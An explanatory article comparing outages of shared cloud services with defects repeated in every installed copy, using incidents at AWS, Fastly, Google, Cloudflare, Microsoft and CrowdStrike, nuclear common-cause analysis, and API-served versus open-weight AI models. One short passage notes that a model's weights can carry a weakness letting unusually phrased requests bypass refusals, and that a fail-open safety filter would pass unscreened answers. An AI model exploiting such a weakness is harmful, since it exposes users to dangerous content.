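# Outages of a shared service and defects repeated in every installed copy

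## Two ways one fault reaches many users

Software can fail for many people at once in two ways. In a shared-service failure, a single running service they all depend on stops or misbehaves, as Amazon's S3 storage service did in 2017. A replicated defect is the same flaw in every separately installed copy of a program, each of which can fail without the others. One example is the 2024 update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world.

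An outage of a shared service and a defect repeated in every installed copy may look alike to a user, but they differ in how the harm is stopped and how a fix reaches everyone who needs one. This difference now matters for artificial intelligence as well, because developers release models in both forms. Some keep a model on their own servers and let customers query it over a network, while others publish the model as a file for anyone to download.

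### A word processor in the browser and one on the laptop

Google Docs runs on Google's servers and opens in a browser. The desktop version of Microsoft Word is a program that each user installs. Each has had a well-documented fault in recent years, and most of the terms used here come from those two faults.

A fault is a flaw, such as a wrong line of code or a bad setting. A failure is an event in which the service a user receives differs from what it should be. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave these definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2004 and stressed the difference between the two. A fault can lie dormant for a long time until an input, called the trigger, activates it.

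According to Google's full incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the fault dates from 29 May 2025, when Google added a feature to Service Control. This program checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. The new code could not handle blank fields. Engineers released it region by region and saw nothing wrong, because no quota policy then in force caused the new code to run. Two weeks later, on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system, spread to every region within seconds, and crashed Service Control in all of them. Google's services began to refuse requests, and Google (2025) listed Docs, Gmail, Drive and dozens of cloud products among those affected.

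Containment means stopping a fault from doing further harm, whether or not anyone has fixed its cause. Google's engineers had built in a "red-button" switch to turn off the new check, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. This stopped the flawed code from running but did not remove it. Full recovery took longer, up to two hours and 40 minutes in one large region, where restarting programs overloaded a database by all accessing it at once.

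Word's fault came with version 2409 in the autumn of 2024. According to Microsoft's *Locally saved Word files with capitalized file extensions* (2024), the program could delete a file after saving it if the file's name contained a # or an extension in capitals, such as .DOCX. This happened when the user edited the file, tried to close Word, and saved when the program offered to. People who always saved by hand before closing were not affected. The fault was in every copy, meaning every separately installed or stored instance of the software, but the copies failed at different times.

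While Microsoft looked for the cause, it suggested some stopgaps. TechRadar's *Microsoft Word is accidentally deleting documents rather than saving them* reported that one was to go back to an earlier version of Word. This is a rollback, which means returning a service or a copy to an earlier version that people believe works. Each user had to do it separately. The lasting fix came through a repair channel, the path by which a fix gets from its maker to a running copy. The fix could not restore documents that Word had already deleted. Microsoft described it as a "service change", finished rolling it out on 8 October, and told anyone still having trouble to close every Office program and open Word again. A copy of Word that was left open may therefore have kept the fault for a while after the rollout finished.

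Reach is the share of affected copies that one party can change or stop without each holder's cooperation. Google's reach over Docs is nearly total because almost all of Docs is on Google's machines. Microsoft's reach over Word is high, but a laptop that has been switched off all month, or one whose administrator has blocked updates, keeps its old copy.

### Where the fault sits, and who can change it

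The location of a fault does not determine whether one party can fix it everywhere. A fault may be in one running service or in many copies, and in either case, one party may or may not be able to change everything the fault affects. A maker can sometimes fix software that runs on customers' own machines, as with Word, and cannot always fix what runs in the cloud.

| | One party can change everything affected | No one party can |
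|---|---|---|
| One running service | A cloud store, which its operator mends once for every customer | A vendor's server that still runs but that nobody maintains any more |
| Many copies | Software on customers' machines with automatic updates | Published files, which each holder can replace but nobody can replace for everyone |

A fault in a shared service affects every user, but it can usually be repaired for all of them in one place. An unmaintained server is an exception. Suppose a small company makes door locks that check in with its server, and the company folds. The server may go on running in a rented rack until the bill goes unpaid. A fault could still be fixed there for every lock owner, but nobody has both the password and a reason to use it.

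A product's position in this table can also change. If a user turns off automatic updates, the maker can no longer update that copy remotely, and a vendor that goes bankrupt may within a week lose the ability to update any copy.

Where the fault lies also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues define a system by its boundary with whatever it serves, and each of its components is itself a system. To someone writing in Google Docs, the June 2025 outage was the failure of one service. To Google's engineers, it was a replicated defect, since every region ran its own copy of Service Control and every copy had the same flaw. To the customers of Ventrata, a company that relied on Google's cloud, the fault appeared to lie with Ventrata. Ventrata at first reported that its own systems were operational, although some of its customers' web orders and payments were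 failing. Avižienis and colleagues say that failures ordinarily spread this way, with one system's failure becoming an external fault for the next system that depends on it.

Google had control of every copy, however one counts them, which is why containment took minutes. For repair, then, control matters more than location. But the same system that let Google change a quota everywhere within seconds also delivered the blank fields everywhere within seconds. Google's promises afterwards included spreading such data in steps, with time between them to notice a problem.

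### Shared equipment and common causes in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers were drawing a similar distinction decades before these outages. A reactor has spare safety equipment, such as two emergency diesel generators where one would be enough. The spare helps only if whatever disables one generator leaves the other working. If both rely on the same supply of cooling water, losing that water stops both. If each has its own supply but the manufacturer fitted both with the same weak part, they may still fail in the same emergency, even though nothing connects them.

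A 2018 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recounts how analysts came to treat these cases separately. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used one name, common-mode failure, for every kind of dependence. A 1983 procedures guide separated these kinds. When several safety systems rely on one support system, the dependence follows from the plant's design, and analysts generally include it in the fault tree, the diagram that shows which combinations of broken parts add up to an accident. When components are merely similar in design, manufacturer, testing or maintenance, the guide used the term common-cause failure, which analysts have since mostly reserved for such cases. The term now means the failure of several redundant components from a shared cause within the period the analysis covers. Analysts treat hazards that strike a whole site, such as earthquakes, separately.

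The division is practical because shared equipment appears on the plant's drawings, while a careless maintenance routine, which can disable a set of spares just as thoroughly, does not. Analysts therefore add a separate term for common-cause failure to their models to cover influences they have not modelled individually. After a generator fails, operators have often tried to show that its twin is sound by starting it, but the NRC does not accept that a successful start removes or even reduces the potential for a common-cause failure. Similarly, a copy of Word that saves a document properly can still contain the fault.

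Components that look different can also share a weakness. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a 1998 case in which two types of feedwater pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a turbine, failed at one plant. That difference should have protected the plant, but both types had trouble with their packing, the material that seals a pump around its shaft.

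Two copies of the same version of a program are identical, unlike two generators from the same factory, which differ a little in wear and assembly. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) lists identical software in control systems meant to back each other up as one condition that can expose a plant to common-cause failure. A design defect can survive all testing and remain in every copy until an unusual plant condition triggers it. The NRC does not think that traditional design analysis can predict how likely this is, so it asks applicants to work out what would happen to the plant if it occurred. It also warns that digital control systems often share networks, controllers and power supplies. A single cabinet in a modern plant can therefore contain both repeated defects and shared components whose failure would affect several systems.

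### Models on a server and models in a file

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the files containing the weights and strong enough hardware can run the model. An API-served model stays on servers that its developer or a contracted host controls. Users send it requests and get answers through an application programming interface (API), without receiving the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change. People can train such a model further on their own data, compress it or merge it with another. The result is a derivative model, which may or may not inherit a given flaw.

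An API-served model therefore belongs with the cloud store in the table, and an open-weight model with the published files. Some arrangements fall between the two. For example, a company that hosts an open-weight model can repair it for its own customers but for nobody else. Google's list of products affected by the June 2025 outage included the Vertex Gemini API, through which businesses query its Gemini models. The outage would not have affected someone running a downloaded model on a home computer.

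A fault in a model may be a tendency spread across its weights rather than a single line of code. For example, the model may comply with a request it would normally refuse if the request takes an unusual form. Every unmodified copy of those weights has the same weakness, which the same kind of request can trigger.

### No answer, and a bad answer

Google's failure and Word's differ in what the software did, regardless of where it ran. In June 2025 Google's servers returned a standard error code for an unavailable service, while Word kept running and removed the document. Avižienis and colleagues would call the loss of all service a halt failure and the delivery of wrong results a content failure, and they classify separately whether the system signals the failure to its users. They use "outage" for any period of incorrect service, but in everyday speech the word means that a service has stopped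 responding. It is clearer to distinguish a failure of availability, when users get no answer, from a failure of behaviour, when they get a wrong or harmful answer from a service that looks healthy. The NRC makes a similar distinction for reactor controls, which may fail to act when they should or may act when they should not.

Failures of availability are usually noticed quickly. Google's engineers were working on theirs within two minutes. But the public waited about an hour for the first notice, because the outage had also taken down the system Google uses to post notices, and some customers who ran their own monitoring on Google's cloud got no warning. A failure of behaviour can go unnoticed for much longer. A model that invents a drug dose, or gives a stranger working instructions for a weapon, returns its answer at the usual speed and with no error code. Somebody has to read the answer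 and judge it, and judgements differ. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that people may recognise some failures only from their consequences. When a copy runs on a private machine, the holder may be the only person who can read the answer.

An operator with enough control over a service can exchange one kind of failure for the other. Switching off a misbehaving service leaves its users with no answers, which is often the lesser harm. The exchange can also go the other way. After the outage, Google committed to making Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when one of its checks breaks. That seems sensible for a quota, where the worst result is some unmetered use. If a developer applied the same design to a filter that screens a model's answers for dangerous content, answers would reach users unscreened whenever the filter crashed.

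## When one shared service stops

Amazon's Simple Storage Service, or S3, stores files, such as the pictures on a shop's website, for other companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs S3 separately in each of its regions, groups of data centres in one part of the world. On 28 February 2017, S3 stopped working in the Northern Virginia region.

### A mistyped command at Amazon

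According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the S3 team was investigating why its billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 am Pacific time, a team member following a standard procedure entered a command to remove a few servers that the billing process used. One input was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended, including some that supported S3's index and placement subsystems. The index subsystem records where every file in the region is, and S3 needs it to read, list, add or delete files. The placement subsystem finds room for new files and depends on the index. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests during the restart.

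Customers could start reading, listing and deleting files again at 12:26 pm. The index had fully recovered by 1:18. The placement subsystem, which could start recovering only once the index was working, finished at 1:54, four hours and 17 minutes after the command. Customers could then add files normally.

To bring S3 back for every customer, the engineers only had to restart two subsystems. They did not have to find a bug in the code that stored the files, and nobody outside Amazon had to do anything. The repair still took over four hours, mainly because the restart was so large. AWS had built these subsystems to lose servers without customers noticing, and it removed servers routinely, but it had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, so restarting it and checking that the index's records were intact took longer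 than AWS expected. The placement subsystem could be restored only after the index.

AWS also had trouble telling customers what was happening, because the program its staff used to update the public status page depended on S3. Until 11:37, two hours into the outage, staff could not change the status of individual services, so they posted on Twitter and put a banner on the page. ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* at first reported an outage of two and a half hours, beginning at 11:35.

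The outage did not spread to S3 in other regions, and ITPro noted that businesses with copies of their data in several regions had been prepared for it. AWS then changed the tool used to remove servers so that it worked more slowly and stopped before any subsystem fell below its minimum capacity. It also brought forward plans to divide the index into smaller "cells", so that a failure would affect less of the service and engineers could test how to restart each part.

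### A dormant bug at Fastly

Fastly runs a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep copies of websites' content close to their readers. On 12 May 2021, it began releasing software that contained a bug. The bug had no effect until 8 June, when a customer triggered it by making a valid change to their settings. Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage*, written on Fastly's behalf, reports that 85% of the network then returned errors.

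The errors began at 9:47 UTC, and Fastly's monitoring detected them within a minute. Engineers identified the customer's setting at 10:27 and then disabled it. Services began to recover at 10:36, and most were back by 11:00. Fastly began deploying a fix for the bug itself at 17:25.

Fastly therefore contained the fault almost seven hours before starting to repair it. During those hours the bug was still on its servers, as it had been since May, but the setting that triggered it was off. Containment can come first because engineers can disable a setting once they know that it brings the servers down, but they need to know why before they can write a lasting fix. Until the fix arrives, another customer might choose the same setting unless the operator blocks it.

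Rockwell's figures for the recovery are slightly inconsistent. He writes that 95% of the network was operating normally within 49 minutes of 9:47, or by 10:36, but his timeline shows services only beginning to recover at 10:36. Both could be right if Fastly's servers recovered before its customers' websites did. Medina (2021), in *Inside the Fastly Outage*, used measurements from outside Fastly's network and put the end of the outage at about 10:50, so it lasted about an hour for readers of affected websites.

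### Control over every server

Fastly's outage resembled Google's of June 2025. The public saw one service stop, but the bug was in software running on many servers, and the operator contained it quickly because it controlled them all. If customers had owned the servers and controlled their settings, Fastly would have known at 10:27 which setting to avoid, but would then have had to persuade each customer to avoid it.

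On 12 November 2026, people around the world lost access to their mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and Microsoft could not repair it quickly even though it had access to the servers. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a latent defect in its gateway servers, which handle connections to Exchange Online and other services. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reported that the defect had arrived in a fix for those servers. Microsoft had started rolling out the fix in July, and it had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on newer machines.

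Several ordinary events combined to trigger the outage. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, had moved to the same gateway about 15 hours earlier. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft keeps two gateway systems of different design so that services can switch between them in this way when one has trouble. When North American demand peaked, tasks on the servers queued for the same internal resource until the servers stopped responding. Microsoft's systems redirected traffic from those servers to the ones still working, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive.

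Microsoft controlled all of these servers, yet the main disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Fastly had been able to turn off one customer's setting, but Microsoft's trigger was the traffic from people trying to use their email. Whenever engineers restored a server, the waiting traffic overwhelmed it again. Microsoft's normal rollback tools also couldn't quickly undo a change that was several months old, so engineers had to build a new update that returned the code to its earlier state.

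The engineers then had to apply the update. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) listed five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back to work. The engineers could do this in large groups, sometimes more than half a region at a time, because all the servers had one owner. But the work still grew with the number of servers, as it would for a defect in many separately owned machines.

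A rollback can be much faster when the change is recent and the previous version is at hand. Cloudflare (2025), which like Fastly carries traffic for other companies' websites, described such a case from 18 November 2025. Every few minutes it sends all its servers a new file that helps a machine-learning model distinguish bots from people. A change to a database's permissions added duplicate entries to the file. The software could accept no more than 200 entries and crashed when the larger file arrived. Once engineers knew the cause, they stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had an earlier version on servers worldwide by 14:30.

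Finding the cause had taken much longer. Customers' traffic had shown errors since 11:28. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the system sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to go down too. Both the bad files and the good one reached the whole network within minutes because Cloudflare had built the system to respond quickly to new kinds of bots.

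Slower distribution gives engineers time to catch a mistake, but it can also delay a correction. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* described an internal memo about an incident, separate from the outage, in which an urgent fix took five to six days to reach Microsoft's systems worldwide. The executive who wrote the memo set a goal of deploying urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detection, and acknowledged that Microsoft was not yet meeting it.

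### An empty address for Amazon's database

Single-point repair means restoring a service for all its users by correcting a fault in one place. An AWS outage in October 2025 is the most detailed example of its limits. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses in many of its own products.

Computers find a service like DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns the service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, DynamoDB's main DNS entry for the Northern Virginia region became empty. Programs that relied on that entry could no longer open new connections to the database.

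AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traced this to the software that updates these entries automatically. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly produces a plan of which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Another, the DNS Enactor, puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centres. They contained a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order. That night they happened as follows:

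1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan then in use, and started applying it. It met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied the newest and began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional entry and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then and did not prevent this.
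4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use. This removed every address from the entry and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan.

This fault could arise only because AWS ran more than one Enactor, which it did for resilience. The software could not correct the empty entry, so people had to do it. They identified the problem by 12:38 am and had restored the DNS information by 2:25 am. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded the old information they had stored.

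AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. This contained the flaw in its other regions as well. AWS was again using its control of many copies of the same program.

### What still failed after the repair

The DNS repair restored customers' access to the database in under three hours, but some services that depended on the database took longer to recover. AWS's times show how long some of them took.

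| What recovered | When, Pacific time | Time after the DNS repair |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to DynamoDB | 2:40 am, 20 October | 15 minutes |
| Normal launches of new virtual machines | 1:50 pm, 20 October | 11 hours 25 minutes |
| Services that run customers' packaged programs | 2:20 pm, 20 October | 11 hours 55 minutes |
| The last stalled clusters of Redshift, a database for analysing data | 4:05 am, 21 October | 25 hours 40 minutes |

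The virtual machines belonged to EC2, the AWS service that rents out computing power. Those already running stayed healthy. To start a new one, EC2 needs an active "lease" on the physical server that will host it. The lease is a record that a management program keeps up to date by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed while the database was unreachable, and leases gradually expired.

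When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that attempts expired before the program could finish them, and it then queued new attempts. The program could make no progress even though DynamoDB was working again, a state AWS called "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this. At 4:14 am, after trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program. This cleared the queues, and by 5:28 the program had renewed every lease.

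The backlog then moved to the program that gives each new virtual machine its network settings, so some machines started without a working connection. AWS's load balancers, which share out traffic among machines, began sending traffic to machines that were not yet connected. Automatic health checks failed even where the equipment was sound, and the load balancers repeatedly took good machines out of service and put them back. Engineers switched off part of this automatic response at 9:36 am, which ended the connection errors seven hours after the DNS entry had been corrected.

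These delays were new problems caused by the first failure, and engineers had to deal with each one separately. Restoring the shared service could even make things worse for a time, because everything that had been waiting for it came back at once. This happened on a smaller scale at Cloudflare. After it replaced the bad file, so many people tried to log in to its dashboard that it became hard to reach again until about 15:30.

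Operators can sometimes keep a backlog from becoming a permanent loss. During the November 2026 outage, Microsoft had Exchange Online retry delayed messages for 48 hours instead of 24, and it found that no business email was permanently lost. IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Microsoft's final report, said that some delayed messages to personal mailboxes unused for more than 30 days were returned to their senders as undeliverable. Microsoft's system for removing malicious messages after delivery had also slowed down, so some of those messages stayed in inboxes longer than usual.

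An outage can also affect other companies' products. While Exchange Online was down, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the tools that connect their AI products to Microsoft 365, and neither company could fix those errors itself.

### When the way out needs the failed service

In October 2025, AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own tools before they could continue the recovery. By 1:15 am, temporary measures had reconnected some internal services to DynamoDB and restored the tools the engineers needed. An operator with the authority to change every server may be temporarily unable to do so if the programs it uses to make changes depend on what has failed.

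AWS's customers had a similar problem when they tried to report the outage. The website for support requests switched to another region, as designed, but a system that supplied information about customers' accounts began returning invalid responses, and the website blocked legitimate users. AWS had set up the website to skip that system if it was unavailable, but had not prepared for invalid responses. Customers could not open or update support cases until 2:40 am.

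Running a service in another region did not always help. Redshift customers in every AWS region temporarily could not run queries with one type of login, because Redshift checked those logins through a service in Northern Virginia. Customers who used a different type of login were unaffected.

Most of Cloudflare's customers also could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings. Its login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, which had also failed. Customers who wanted to change their settings to rely less on Cloudflare might therefore have been unable to, unless they were already logged in or had another way to make the change.

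Customers cannot repair a shared service, but those with an alternative can sometimes switch to it. Medina compared four websites during the Fastly outage. Amazon's shopping site normally divided its traffic among three delivery networks, including Fastly. It stopped sending visitors directly to Fastly at about 10:16 UTC, but some of its pages still failed to load because they contained items from Fastly's servers. eBay had the same problem, even though visitors reached its site through a different network, Akamai. By about 10:40, both companies had moved enough of these items off Fastly for most people to use their sites.

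The New York Times had no second delivery network. At about 10:30 it began directing readers to its own servers in Google's cloud. The change reached people gradually because many computers had stored the old address, but nearly all readers could open the site by 10:40. Reddit also relied on Fastly alone for its main site, which stayed unavailable until Fastly restored its service.

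## When every installed copy has the same defect

When Fastly repaired its network in June 2021, Reddit's website came back for everyone without readers having to do anything. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers at hospitals, banks and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but its customers still had to get their own machines working again, often one at a time.

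### Twenty inputs where the template declared 21

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Each protected computer runs its own copy of a program called the sensor. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out "channel files", which hold patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), it does this several times a day to keep up with new attacks. In July 2024 the channel files did not go through the same stages as the code, and customers who had chosen to stay a version behind could still receive them straight away.

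CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) dates the fault to February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor came out. This version could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's analysts described such attacks by filling in a template, and the sensor compared each entry with an input, a piece of information about what the computer was doing. The template declared 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

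The mismatch did no harm for almost five months. In the tests, and in the four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April, the 21st entry was a wildcard. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing input. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets, and one of them had a specific criterion in the 21st entry instead of a wildcard. CrowdStrike had a program that checked channel files before release, but the file passed because the program used the 21 inputs declared in the template, not the number the sensor actually had.

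Windows crashed the next time it notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe. The sensor looked up the 21st entry in a list of 20, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and the code had no check to prevent it. The sensor took whatever was in memory after the list, treated it as the address of a piece of text, and tried to read from that address. The address did not point to valid memory, so Windows shut down with a blue error screen.

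In an ordinary program, such a mistake would usually crash only that program. But this one occurred in the sensor's driver, which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), which confirmed the out-of-bounds read from crash reports, explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart as a normal application can. Security firms accept this risk because a kernel driver can see activity across the whole machine and is hard for an attacker to disable. It can also start before malware does, which is why CrowdStrike's driver loads early in start-up. After a crash, the computer restarted, loaded the driver and the faulty file again, and could crash again.

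Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 also began with a file that crashed the program reading it, but Cloudflare could still send its servers a good file while that program was failing.

### 78 minutes for the file and days for the machines

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a corrected one at 05:27, which protected machines that had not yet received the faulty version. That evening, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) told customers that "a fix has been deployed". The corrected file was available, but a crashed computer could use it only if the computer stayed on long enough to download it.

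CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to first restart each machine to give it a chance to download the new file. It strongly recommended using a network cable instead of Wi-Fi, because the download had to finish before the next crash and a computer connects considerably faster by cable.

If restarting did not work, someone had to remove the file by hand. Microsoft's *KB5042429* describes a tool that automated part of this. An administrator used a working Windows computer to put the tool on a USB drive. Someone then plugged the drive into the crashed computer, restarted it, and chose the drive from the start-up menu. The tool deleted the faulty file, and the computer could restart normally.

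Many organisations encrypt their computers' disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that keeps a thief from reading a stolen disk. Encryption can also keep a repair tool from deleting a file, so the person at the keyboard might have to type in that computer's own recovery key. Microsoft offered a second method that was less likely to need the key, but it required an administrator password for the computer. If the computer couldn't be started from a USB drive or over the local network, and the manual steps also failed, the remaining option was to wipe it and reinstall Windows.

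At ten minutes per machine, a company with 3,000 crashed computers would need 500 hours of labour, plus time to travel between offices and find keys. Microsoft engaged more than 5,000 support engineers to help (Microsoft, 2024). CrowdStrike published a video showing remote workers how to repair their own laptops if their employers told them to. Everyone who has to carry out a repair must also be able to recognise the genuine instructions, and criminals took advantage of the confusion. CrowdStrike warned on its hub about a fake recovery manual and a fake crash-reporting tool that installed malware.

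Administrators could not work on cloud virtual machines in person, but these machines were in some ways easier to repair. They could detach a crashed machine's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy machine, delete the file, and put the disk back. They could also roll the machine back to a state saved before 04:09, but would lose anything it had stored since that save.

CrowdStrike regained some ability to repair machines remotely. It introduced automated techniques on 22 July, and the next day it added the faulty file to its cloud service's list of dangerous files. It said this could free some machines from the cycle of crashes if they had a strong network connection. The flawed code in the sensor took longer to correct. CrowdStrike first changed its checking program to accept only a wildcard in the 21st entry, which made the mismatch harmless again. Fastly had similarly disabled one customer's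 setting before it fixed its bug.

| What happened | Time after the faulty file's release |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike replaced the file | 78 minutes |
| CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques | About 3 days |
| More than 97% of Windows sensors were online | Nearly 6 days |
| About 99% of Windows sensors were online | Nearly 11 days |
| CrowdStrike's target date for releasing corrected sensor code to all customers | 3 weeks |

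### What the recovery figures measure

The two percentages in the table compare the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online with the number before the update, a total that includes every machine that never crashed. CrowdStrike reported over 97% on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike says most Falcon sensors now up and running* took the first figure to mean that the vast majority of the affected sensors had recovered. That may well have been true, but the figure does not establish it.

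Calculating how many crashed machines were running again requires knowing what share of all sensors had crashed. If one in ten had crashed and exactly 97% of the usual number were online on 24 July, the missing 3% would be 30% of the crashed machines. If half had crashed, the same 3% would be 6% of them. By 29 July the gap was about 1%, which according to CrowdStrike is also how much the number normally varies from week to week, so that figure is consistent with a complete recovery but also with many machines still being down. A new computer bought to replace a crashed one would presumably also count as a sensor online.

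There is no exact count of the crashed machines either. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The figure is not a total of crash reports, which Microsoft collects only from a sample of the customers who agree to share them. The damage was large for such a small share of computers because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

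Crashed machines could not report their condition, so CrowdStrike tried to infer it from their loss of contact, as its *Dashboards to identify Windows hosts impacted by the content update defect* (2024) describes. Customers could look up which of their machines had received the faulty file and whether those machines had connected to CrowdStrike since. CrowdStrike told them to prioritize any that had unexpectedly stopped connecting between 04:00 and 05:30. A laptop whose owner had closed it at that time could look much the same as one that had crashed. CrowdStrike acknowledged some false alarms, and the list at first also included machines with older sensors that the file could not harm.

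The best independent measurements come from American hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used a project that was already scanning hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Few of these were probably coincidences, since they recorded 128 interruptions on the day of the outage with one of their two methods, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. In the scans of hospitals' address ranges, 58.1% of the disruptions ended within six hours, but 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours.

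These scans could detect only public internet-facing services at hospitals that use one brand of records software. A hospital's patient portal might be working again while computers on its wards were still down, so the times probably reflect mostly the repair of servers, which administrators would tend to fix first. Tully and colleagues also write that nobody could repair the machines over the internet. That was true of many, but some could still download the correction themselves, as CrowdStrike's advice about restarting shows.

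### When an update cuts off the next update

Just before 04:09 on 19 July, CrowdStrike could change almost every connected sensor. The crash is evidence of this, since CrowdStrike had changed millions of machines without asking their users. A few minutes later it could no longer change many of them, although nobody had revoked its permission and its own servers were working. The sensor could receive a file only while Windows was running, and the sensor kept crashing Windows.

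A vendor can therefore update every installed copy until a defect breaks the update mechanism. A defect can seriously harm users without doing this. The Word fault of 2024 deleted people's documents, which is arguably worse than a crash, but Word could still receive its fix. AWS also lost some of its repair tools in 2025, but its engineers could restore them without visiting customers.

McAfee, an antivirus company, made a similar mistake in 2010. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024) reports that McAfee sent out an update that deleted important system files from Windows XP, and the affected computers crashed and restarted repeatedly. McAfee's chief technology officer at the time was George Kurtz, who later co-founded CrowdStrike and was running it in 2024.

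Defects of this kind also occur outside security software and the kernel. The American company LockState sold door locks that owners could manage over the internet. On 7 August 2017, it accidentally sent one model, the 6000i, software meant for another, the 7000i. The locks could then not reconnect to LockState's web service, so the company could not send them the right software. Threatpost's *Smart Locks Bricked by Bad Update* (2017) reported that more than 500 customers were affected, about 200 of them hosts on the rental site Airbnb.

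LockState knew what had gone wrong and told customers promptly, but it could no longer fix the locks remotely. Customers had to mail the lock back for repair or ask for a replacement. HotHardware's *LockState Smart Locks Bricked, Left Stupid And Locked In OTA Update Debacle* reported a wait of 14 to 18 days for one of these options. In the meantime, many customers could still open their doors with an ordinary metal key, which did not depend on the lock's software.

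Samsung had a similar problem in March 2025 with some of its 2024 soundbars. ChannelNews' *Samsung Responds to Firmware Issue That Bricked Q990D Soundbar* reported that an update left the soundbars stuck in television input mode and that they stopped working. Samsung withdrew the update, which protected soundbars that had not yet installed it. A later update would normally correct a bad one, but heise online's *Samsung confirmed* reported that this did not seem possible here. Samsung offered free repairs, even for soundbars out of warranty, and owners generally had to send them in.

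A company that repairs products by post can run short of parts when thousands of copies fail together. TechRadar's *Samsung promises to repair soundbars bricked by its disastrous software update* quoted one British owner who had heard from an authorised repairer that the soundbars needed a new main circuit board and that Samsung had run out of them. This is one customer's account of a phone call, but the shortage is plausible because a company stocks spare parts for the number of breakdowns it expects, and a defect in every copy can cause far more than that in a week.

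ChannelNews also reported that owners who had installed the update from a USB stick had no trouble. If so, the fault may have come from how the soundbars received the update over the network, but Samsung had not explained the failure when heise online reported on it.

### Copies that were switched off

A computer that was off or disconnected throughout the 78 minutes in which CrowdStrike distributed its faulty file never received it, and got the corrected file when it next connected. The faulty file went out just after midnight in New York and early in the afternoon in Sydney, so office computers were presumably more likely to be off, and to avoid the file, in America than in Australia. The time of day made less difference to servers, which usually run all night.

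If these computers ran version 7.11 or later, their sensors lacked the same check as those that crashed, and they kept running only because nothing triggered the fault. Computers with version 7.10 or earlier did not have the faulty feature, so some customers avoided the crash because they had not updated the sensor's code for five months.

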